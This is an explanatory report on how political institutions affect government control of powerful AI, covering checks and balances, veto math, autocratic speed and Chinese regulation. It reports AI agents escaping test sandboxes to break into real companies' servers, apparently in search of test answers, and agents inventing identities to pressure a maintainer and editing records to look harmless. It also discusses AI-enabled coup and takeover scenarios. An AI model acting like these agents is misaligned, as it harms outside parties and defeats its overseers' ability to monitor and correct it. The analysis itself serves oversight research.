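# Political Institutions and the Control of Powerful AI: What Helps and Hurts Government Oversight

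## What does it mean for a state to control an AI system?

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's ability to direct and restrain the people who build and run AI systems, including its own agencies. Governments have considerable control over drug makers, airlines and nuclear plants. It is less clear how much they have over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and how much that depends on how a country is governed. Divided power, disclosure rules, whistleblower protections and independent courts seem as if they should help, but they can also slow a government down when it needs to act quickly. An autocracy, which has few of these institutions and rules, might lose control of a powerful AI system sooner than a democracy would, or later, or in a different way.

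For years people could discuss this only as a question about the future. In the summer of 2026 it acquired some cases.

### The containment failures of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent system, which is software built on AI models that works through many steps without a person directing each one. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Gold (2026) reported in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement.

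Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. Its staff had been measuring how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in an isolated test environment. The models got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers looking for the answers to the test. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the will of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it.

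The first half of that definition fits. The second half depends on who knew what, and the accounts differ. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company realized what had happened only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone public. OpenAI replied that this account had inaccuracies but did not say which. In late August, OpenAI published a longer report. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* highlighted its disclosure that an internal team had noticed by May 26, weeks before the breach, that models were reaching the open internet. That warning sign did not lead to a response that prevented the break-in. The problem seems to have been less that nobody could stop the models than that nobody with the authority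 to do so was following them closely.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access. They mostly treated the real targets as part of the exercise. One older model continued even after identifying the system as real in its reasoning, while the newest stopped once it recognized this. On August 5 Meta disclosed a similar breach, which it had learned about from Irregular, the outside testing company that had also worked on Anthropic's tests. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during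 security test*, adds that OpenAI had reported another case of its own the day before.

One of the failures happened inside a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. The agents did not escape containment, since the testers had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The activity began on July 25. The institute's security monitoring detected it on July 28, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

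### Three links in a chain

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Asking whether "the humans" were in control therefore treats several groups as one. For a state and an AI system, at least three groups matter: the engineers, the government and the citizens.

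Control of an AI system can be technical, state or public, and one kind can exist without another. Technical control means that the people running the system can direct, correct and stop it. State control means that the government can direct and restrain those people, whether they work for a company or a government agency. Public control means that citizens can restrain the government that holds the system through elections, legislatures, courts and the press.

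In the British case, technical control failed while the government's authority over the institute stayed the same. For three days, AI agents did things their operators had not authorized and did not know about. During that time, ministers could still have ordered the tests to stop, and Parliament could still have called the ministers to account.

Anthropic's case is nearly the reverse. Its staff halted all such tests the same day they found suspicious transcripts, so the engineers could clearly stop the system. But the company itself decided to look for problems, to stop the tests and, a week later, to publish what it had found. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not know, because companies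 report such incidents voluntarily. State control is weak when a government learns of a failure only if a company chooses to report it, even if the company can reliably stop its system.

Public control can fail even when technical control and state control are complete. An autocrat has both of these if engineers can halt or retrain a system at will and its developers obey every order. But if citizens cannot find out what the system is for, sue the ruler or vote the ruler out, they may be safe from a runaway machine and still be in danger from the person who commands it. Some people in democracies also think state control is enough. In September 2026, with Congress divided over what to do, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. That is at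 least a coherent theory of state control, but it leaves no role for anyone who might need to restrain the president.

Each link in the chain of control depends on the links below it. If engineers cannot stop a system, a minister's order to stop it achieves nothing, and if the minister has no power over the company, voters gain little by replacing the minister. But strong lower links do not guarantee strong higher ones, because perfect technical control is as useful to a tyrant as to a parliament.

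### Watching someone who knows more than you do

Each link is a case of what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who usually knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. The principal sees only part of what the agent does. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to ministers, and ministers to officials. Officials rely on companies, and companies now hand work to AI models.

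Oversight is the attempt to make up for this by finding out what a system and its operators are doing, judging it, and being able to change it. Chin and colleagues describe almost the same sequence as a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Separating the steps is useful because oversight can fail at any of them. In May 2026, for example, somebody at OpenAI did find out, but oversight failed afterwards.

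The inquiry into that incident shows how many principals and agents a single inspection can involve. OpenAI chose to let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI models, into its offices for a total of six days. The agents' misconduct had lasted about two months, but The Indian Express reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers had more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they used AI models to read them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found those models "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation. The researchers thus depended on OpenAI for access and on AI models to read the transcripts, and could not fully check either the company or the models. Their 91-page account still gave the public much more information than it had before, and OpenAI supported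 its publication.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a principal, such as a legislature, to oversee an agent, such as a government agency. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature samples the agency's work, reads its papers, visits its offices and holds hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up rules and procedures that let affected people and interest groups spot violations and raise them with the agency, a court or the legislature itself, and then waits for them to do so. McCubbins and Schwartz were answering the complaint that Congress neglected its duty to supervise the executive. They argued that Congress had sensibly preferred fire alarms. A legislature on patrol spends most of its time on conduct that troubles nobody, and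 still misses violations because it only samples. Fire alarms also shift much of the work of monitoring to the people who care most about the violations.

The case for relying on fire alarms is weaker for AI than it was for the US civil service of the 1980s. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind situations like that of a business refused a permit, which knows it has a grievance, whereas someone whose data an AI agent has copied may never know. The Hugging Face breach did set off a fire alarm, since the company noticed it and told the police and the public. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools. Of the three organizations that Anthropic's models had entered, the two that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing, in one or more cases presumably for months, given the April date. Those intrusions came to light only through a patrol, in which Anthropic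 searched old records. Oversight of AI therefore has to rely more on routine inspection, although Anthropic began its search only because of the alarm at another company.

Control also requires someone who is free to raise an alarm and someone who is obliged to respond, and this is where political institutions matter most obviously. Checks and balances are arrangements that let separate bodies block, inspect or reverse one another's decisions. A veto point is a person or body whose agreement is necessary before a decision takes effect. An ordinary American bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president (or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto), and courts may strike the law down later. Each extra consent that officials need makes it harder to change the status quo, whether they want to shut down a running AI system or switch on a new one.

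### How researchers sort political systems

Regime type is the usual shorthand for which institutions a country has. The most widely used classification comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and has four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its government or legislature. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free and fair, or people lack the freedom to speak and organize that fair elections require. An electoral democracy has both free and fair elections and those freedoms. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, equality before the law, and protection of individual liberties. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

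V-Dem also scores each country from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which V-Dem described as about three times the next-largest drop anywhere that year.

| Country | V-Dem class | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy (2026 edition) | Lost liberal status after more than 50 years; 51st of 179 countries on the liberal index |
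| United Kingdom | Liberal democracy (2025 edition) | Among the ten countries that the 2026 edition lists as newly moving toward autocracy |
| Israel | Electoral democracy (2025 edition) | Lost liberal status in the 2024 edition |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy (2025 edition) | No recent change of class |
| China | Closed autocracy (2025 edition) | No recent change of class |

The classes hide differences of degree. The Wikipedia table *V-Dem Democracy Indices*, whose American figure matches V-Dem's own, puts Israel at 0.59 on the liberal index, just above the United States. The scores rest heavily on the judgment of country experts, which may have shifted over time. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, found little global decline in democracy using objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested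 that experts may have become gloomier. A less substantial criticism comes from right-wing critics, who dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders, as Stelter (2026) noted in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*.

The index measures how far a country restrains its executive in general, so a country can score well without any rule requiring AI companies to report accidents. Regime type is therefore a rough, and sometimes poor, guide to the institutions that matter for controlling AI.

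### What would count as evidence

If institutions matter, similar AI failures should turn out differently under different institutions. For example, people should discover failures sooner where staff can speak up safely, or correct them more reliably where a court can order an agency to stop. The best comparison would be between two states that run much the same system, suffer much the same failure and differ in one institution. Comparing a single country before and after it made incident reports compulsory would be nearly as good. If neither comparison is available, a well-documented case can show that a particular inspector's finding or judge's order made an operator change course.

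Evidence could also show that institutions matter little, if failures come to light at the same rate whatever the law and engineers or worried customers do most of the correcting. Some events in 2026 point this way. Anthropic says it searched its records because a competitor had published, and it mentions no inspector or legal duty that made it look. Companies may publish such things more readily in countries where the press is free and they have a reputation to protect, so institutions could still matter indirectly, but this case cannot settle whether they do.

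Researchers cannot directly test how political institutions affect a state's control of frontier AI by comparing countries. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and the two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their institutions. There are also very few examples of a state controlling a frontier model of its own, because companies build them. Britain's AI institute, for example, tested models that American firms had made.

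Differences in wealth also make it hard to isolate the effect of political institutions. Liberal democracies are on average richer than autocracies and have more state capacity, meaning competent officials with the money and authority to carry out policy. If they handled AI failures better, the reason might be mainly their regulators' budgets rather than courts or elections. Exceptions such as China, a closed autocracy with a very capable state, would help to separate the two explanations, but there are few of them. Following one country over time is also difficult, because AI models can change at the same time as its institutions, as they did when American institutions changed sharply in 2025.

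The record is also lopsided, because every failure described above came to light through an American company or a British agency. Such failures may happen mostly in those two countries, or other countries may keep them quiet. Counting public incidents does not show which is true, and it would make the most open countries look the most careless.

Most of the available evidence therefore comes from neighboring subjects. Nuclear command provides decades of evidence about how rulers decide whom to trust with catastrophic weapons. Official statistics and industrial accidents show whether subordinates report bad news to their superiors and whether inspectors find what managers hide. The automated systems that governments already use on their citizens are the closest comparison because they involve real software and real officials, though most are far simpler than a frontier model. None of these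 comparisons is complete. An AI agent, unlike a warhead, can alter the record of what it has done. In the British tests, after someone publicly questioned the code an agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Officials have been known to do the same, so they may be a better comparison on this point.

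## Does dividing power make an AI system easier or harder to control?

The idea that divided power protects a state goes back at least to Polybius, a Greek who wrote about the Roman Republic in the second century BC. He thought Rome was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for advanced AI, retells his account. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known argument of this kind about AI, in which the would-be tyrant is a machine.

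### Harari's argument

In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari says that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers had little to fear from democratic revolutions, but their own subordinates might overthrow them or turn them into puppets. An autocrat who delegates much work to AI gains a new and unusually able subordinate, one that may decide which reports reach the ruler and which options look sensible.

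In a highly centralized state, no one can overrule the ruler, so an AI that wins the ruler over also gains control of the army, the police and the treasury without anyone disobeying an order. An AI that manipulated an American president might still face resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. Yuval Noah Harari concludes that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Nexus* quotes him describing dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield."

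The argument holds only if those other bodies judge independently, so that whatever deceives the president does not automatically deceive them too. Each must also be able to block the president in practice, since a court adds no protection if the army ignores its orders. Harari is also imagining an AI that is trying to gain power. Divided government looks less attractive when a system already has power and starts to malfunction.

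### Many keys to start, one key to stop

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models two fallible people choosing among good and bad projects. Suppose each independently approves a given kind of project with probability *p*. If both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If either can approve it alone, the probability is *p*(2 − *p*), which is higher unless *p* is 0 or 1. Requiring both approvals therefore blocks more bad projects but also more good ones, so neither rule is better in general.

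Suppose a legislature, a court and a regulator are deciding whether to give an AI system new powers that it should not have. Suppose also that the system, or somebody using it, has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly persuading each of them. If all three must approve, the chance of fooling them all is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. An equally gullible lone ruler would give in 30% of the time. This calculation illustrates Harari's argument, which is strong on these numbers.

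But suppose the system already has the powers and becomes dangerous. Each body sees the danger and agrees to an emergency halt with probability 0.7. If the halt needs all three, it succeeds only 34% of the time, against 70% for the lone ruler. Requiring all three to agree kept the system from getting new powers, but it also makes the system harder to stop. If any one body may order the halt, it fails only when all three miss the danger, so it succeeds 97% of the time. However, this rule also causes more false alarms. If each body wrongly wants to stop a harmless system 10% of the time, at least one will do so 27% of the time.

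| Who must agree | Wrongly grants new powers | Halts a dangerous system | Halts a harmless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone ruler | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| All three bodies | 2.7% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 22% | 78% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 66% | 97% | 27% |

The number of bodies that share power matters less than what each has the power to do. A state should need the approval of many bodies to start something, but any one of them should be able to stop it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which proposes a system of checks among AI, people, states and companies, would add another required approval by letting communities refuse AI deployments in their area.

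Governments often have something closer to the reverse. An agency can usually buy an AI system and switch it on under powers it already has, while an American law to ban the system has to get past several veto points. The president can of course order an agency to stop, which is much quicker, but then the halt depends on one person again. (How fast governments really act is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

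The case for a single stop key also depends on how rare dangerous systems are. Suppose that only one in a hundred systems reviewed is dangerous. If any one of three bodies can stop a system, the government stops about 28 harmless systems for every dangerous one it catches. If two of the three must agree, it stops three or four. The single key catches more of the dangerous systems, 97% instead of 78%, but with these numbers it is worth using only if missing a dangerous system does more than about 127 times as much harm as a needless stop. A majority is probably good enough for software that sorts tax returns, but that threshold does not seem hard to meet for a system that could copy itself somewhere out of reach.

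Letting any one of three bodies stop an AI system also helps a manipulator who wants it stopped. A hostile AI or a foreign government, for example, might want to shut down a system that watches for intrusions. It would need to deceive only one body, and if each had an independent 30% chance of being deceived, it would succeed 66% of the time. One remedy is to let any one body order a short pause and require a majority to extend it. This works badly where even a short pause does damage, as it might if the system were running a power grid in midwinter.

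The calculation also leaves out repeated attempts. An AI company that fails to get approval can try again the next year with a better presentation. If each try is independent and has a 2.7% chance of success, a company that tries ten times has a 24% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 97% under a lone ruler. But power granted in a divided system may last longer. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that the status quo becomes harder to change as the number of actors with a veto grows, or as they move further apart ideologically. Judges and officials then become more independent, because the politicians who might overrule them cannot agree to do it. An AI system that has become part of the status quo could benefit in the same way, without having to persuade anyone again after it was approved.

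Tsebelis's critics doubt that policy must adapt slowly when many actors hold vetoes. *Veto Players Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, argues that political actors who deal with one another repeatedly can learn to cooperate, which gives them both stable policies and the ability to adjust them. That seems right for pensions or trade, but it is less reassuring for powerful AI, where they may have only one chance to cooperate.

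### When the bodies make the same mistake

The 2.7% figure assumes that the three bodies judge independently. If they all get their information from the same place and always reach the same verdict, the chance of fooling all three is 30%, the same as for a single ruler. Suppose instead that they reach a shared verdict half the time and judge separately the other half. The chance of fooling all three is then 16%, six times the figure for independent bodies. A halt that any one body can order succeeds 84% of the time instead of 97%, but a halt that needs all three succeeds 52% of the time instead of 34%, because the bodies agree more often.

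Party loyalty is the most familiar reason that officials in separate institutions end up thinking alike. When one loyal party controls all three branches of government, the branches provide little independent check on each other. In Tsebelis's theory, too, a veto changes little when the people who hold it want the same things. *AGI and the division of powers within government*, a 2023 post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that if access to a very powerful AI is expensive or restricted, a party that wins the presidency and both houses of Congress might get a kind of monopoly over it. The opposition would then be trying to check decisions with worse advice than the people who made them.

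Secret intelligence causes a similar problem. If a legislature and a court both rely on the executive's account of what an AI system can do, their agreement is weak evidence that the account is true, because they have checked the executive's reasoning but not its facts. Elected bodies also answer to the same public, and Harari told SpotMedia that democracy collapses if bots and algorithms supply most of the voices in political conversation. This is a weakness in his comparison, because an AI might struggle to deceive Congress, the president and fifty governors one at a time but find it easier to deceive the voters who choose them.

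AI advisers are the newest shared source. In an official survey of 3,152 judicial employees in Colombia, about one in three had used AI systems, most often ChatGPT. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) cite that survey in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* and test 15 models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. The best model scored 0.905 out of 1 on the multiple-choice questions. On questions that needed a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness, although the answers usually seemed to address the question.

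Each branch of government could use a different company's model as a precaution, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Three branches that each bought the best model available could therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

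Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A legislature that uses one AI to check the claims of another should expect the checker to miss some errors for the same reason.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same thing in a much smaller sample of 46 hard science questions. All four models it compared, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, got six of the questions wrong. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to give it consistently, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error.

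These results apply only partly to government. Most come from multiple-choice tests, where a badly written question can lead every model to the same wrong option, and none involves a legislature or a court deciding whether to trust an AI. The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not the share of one adviser's mistakes that a second would repeat. Still, multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 by 0.3 assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, and the evidence is against that.

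Human institutions can lose their independence just by talking to each other. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) points out that people who share information can contaminate one another's judgment, and that waiting for one another causes delay. Legislators and judges who read different documents and hire their own experts will coordinate less smoothly, but their agreement is worth more, partly because they worked separately.

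### Where the comparison breaks down

Harari compares a dictator with a democracy in which many bodies can block the leader, but in some fields real democracies have only one decision-maker. The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Cowen expects a president to claim that a powerful AI is a kind of weapon and to use it at will, perhaps even vetoing other people's access. Where the president decides alone, an AI could deceive the president about as easily as it could deceive a dictator. Congress and the courts may still punish the decision later, but that helps only if the country can recover from it.

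Companies may be a more serious weak point. Harari lists major corporations among the obstacles to an AI takeover, but a few of them build the AI. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, and warn that a failure in one of these services could spread to many organizations at once. If the same few companies supply the legislature, the courts and the ministries, a hidden flaw in one model could affect all of them, even if the constitution carefully separates their powers.

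AI companies could also become powers in their own right. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal use of AI, argues that developers may acquire sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, capabilities traditionally held by states, without any of the checks that democratic states have. A government that depends on a company's AI for critical operations gives that company power over it, even if nobody intended this. In such a country, the one person worth manipulating might be the company's chief executive.

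Autocracies are rarely as simple as one person giving orders. Generals, party factions, security services and relatives compete for influence over the ruler, and each has a reason to expose a rival's favored project as a fraud. The Roman emperor Tiberius let the commander of his guard, Sejanus, control much of the information that reached him, which is close to what Harari fears from an AI. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law got a letter through to warn him, and Tiberius had Sejanus killed. Such warnings depend on personal access and courage, however, and a faction may prefer to make its own deal with the person or AI the ruler trusts. Even when rivals do tell a ruler that an AI is lying, they usually cannot stop the ruler from believing it.

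Rulers also differ widely. Sah compares a centralized country to a fortune managed by one investment manager. If several managers of similar ability each look after a share, the average return stays the same but the swings are smaller. His model predicts that centralized states will have more extreme results, both good and bad, without necessarily doing worse on average. He contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore with Idi Amin's Uganda.

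The lone ruler's 30% chance of being wrong in the calculation above could also be an average of shrewd rulers, whom an AI fools 2% of the time, and foolish ones, whom it fools 58% of the time. An autocracy under a shrewd ruler would be slightly safer than the democracy with three keys. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of ruler a country will get, and Sah notes that one very bad ruler can do damage that lasts for many periods. If losing control of a powerful AI is hard to reverse, a foolish ruler could harm a country more than a shrewd one could help it.

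### A secret race to superintelligence

In the cases so far, the separate bodies at least knew there was a decision to make. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a project that would bypass them. It argues against the proposal that the United States should race China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every mental task. Supporters of a race usually say that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that a democracy should be first.

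Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI system could overwhelm the Chinese armed forces. They argue that such a system would also give its controllers, who might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. A successful coup would become far more likely, and the survival of democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. The race to build the system makes this worse because it has to be quick and secret, which leaves no room for public input and little time for political oversight. Governments in a race are also tempted to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more powerful. The United States could therefore win the race and keep technical control of the system while the public loses control of the government.

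*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online forum post, offers a more concrete scenario. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the program decides to seize power. The president orders the military to capture the data centers, but the AI can defeat the military. Congress demands that the agency hand over control, but the agency can refuse. Harari's second premise fails here because neither the president nor Congress can block the takeover, even if both judge the situation well and independently.

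Ordinary coups are hard partly because they need many people, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that a small group with highly advanced AI could manage without most of them. (A later section looks at what happens to government when AI does the work of its staff.) Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. That would help, but operators cannot fully direct a system that refuses some of their orders. Protecting public control this way therefore means giving up a little technical control and trusting the system to identify illegal orders correctly.

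The strength of this argument depends mainly on how suddenly the advantage arrives. If AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman say, other countries can keep up and nobody gains a decisive lead. The same should hold inside a country, where rival companies, the armed forces and other agencies would have systems nearly as good. An official who tried to seize power with one system would meet resistance from the organizations that had the others. So the argument works best against people who believe superintelligence would arrive quickly and overwhelm everything, who are also the people most likely to want a race.

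Defenders of centralization could reply that a Chinese victory would be worse, and that a democracy in danger has to centralize for a while. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) answers that the United States can beat China at building AI but not at centralizing. It argues that having many independent centers of power is the one advantage an authoritarian rival cannot copy without losing control, so a democracy that centralizes gives up its best advantage. This argument is speculative, since nobody has shown that pluralist countries build better AI. Katzke and Futerman argue instead that if a race is this dangerous, each country should prefer not to race as long as it can check that the other isn't racing either.

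If superintelligence would be as powerful as those racing to build it expect, checks and balances have to work before it exists. The powers that matter would be those over the budget, the data centers and the decision to begin training, and a legislature cannot use them on a project it has not heard of. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide such a project from China, because its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Hiding it from Congress might be easier. Most members of Congress did not know that the original Manhattan Project existed, even though Soviet spies obtained key information from it.

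## Can an autocracy stop a dangerous system faster than a democracy?

A government that knows about a dangerous AI system still has to decide to stop it, and autocracies have a reputation for deciding quickly. In China, the Communist Party directs the ministries, the courts and the legislature, so an official with the leadership's backing can halt a company's work without passing a law, winning a lawsuit or persuading an opposition party. An American official may have to wait for Congress. If an AI system could do irreversible damage within days, a country that needed a new law to stop it might lose control of it before the law passed.

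This is a serious argument, and Chinese officials have several times done roughly what it predicts.

### What Chinese officials have stopped

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticized the way China regulated finance. Ant was about to sell shares in what would have been the largest stock market offering in history. Ten days later, the sale was called off. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, attributes this to central authorities who panicked at Ma's remarks and nudged the securities regulator into blocking the sale, which required no new law.

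The clearest AI case is Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. It began in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December for more than $2 billion. According to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. Regulators summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March and later barred them from leaving China. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the completed deal.

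The order worked, though some observers had doubted that it would achieve much. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a person briefed on the decision thought it was mostly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit with Trump, because finished deals are so hard to unwind. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported on June 12 that Meta had cut all its operating and data ties with Manus. In August, Manus announced that it would become an independent company again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

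Chinese ministries can also move against a whole industry at once. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list and gave the public a month to comment. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), one part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, even one already under way. No earlier revision of the list had come with such a requirement. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

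None of these cases involved an AI system out of control. Ma had embarrassed the regulators, Manus was leaving with Chinese technology, and ChinaTalk sorts the October controls into those protecting intellectual property and those protecting state security. A government that can stop companies for these reasons could presumably also stop one for safety, but only if its officials were looking for that kind of danger.

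### What Chinese regulators look for

The most important body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. A standards committee under it, TC260, drafts many of the technical rules. The planning agency and the industry ministry take part in some policies, and the commerce and science ministries handle exports. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes the resulting policies as layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards.

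China's rules about political content are binding. The *Interim Measures* of 2023, the country's main regulation on generative AI, require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion or damages the national image, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A company whose service could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities, which in practice means getting permission before launch. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in China. They do not apply to a model that a company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was doing with the models that broke into Hugging Face.

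Rules about loss of control are newer and mostly less binding. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces them to a safety framework of September 2024, whose drafters did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this version is not binding but may preview binding standards. TC260 had produced a third version by September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety group Concordia AI.

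The rules became more specific in 2026. On January 1, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added the first provisions on AI to national law. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, they mostly set out what the government will do, such as strengthening risk assessment. In May the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines that call on developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by AI agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer version of the same Reuters report, adds that China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, expects to be the first in the world. On September 1 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for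 particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

In February, a think tank under China's industry ministry also added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Developers may hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

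It is hard to tell how seriously the leadership takes all this. In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on a visit to the same conference, found that the authorities still cared mainly about politically sensitive content and that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that only the previous autumn, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon.

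Recent Chinese models give some reason to doubt that an autocracy would act faster. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese labs as pushing ahead with models tuned for cyber tasks while some American labs slowed their releases over security risks. That month Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing, asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails the United States on a basic safety issue.

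Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run a copy. The October export rules would require a license to release the most capable new models this way, but they exempt technology that is already public and do not cover what a company does with a model inside China. Officials could shut down Z.ai, a leading Chinese lab, within a day, but copies of its published model GLM-5.2 would keep running on computers around the world. Deciding quickly helps much less once a model has been released this way, because there is no single place to switch it off.

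### How the US government halted two models in an evening

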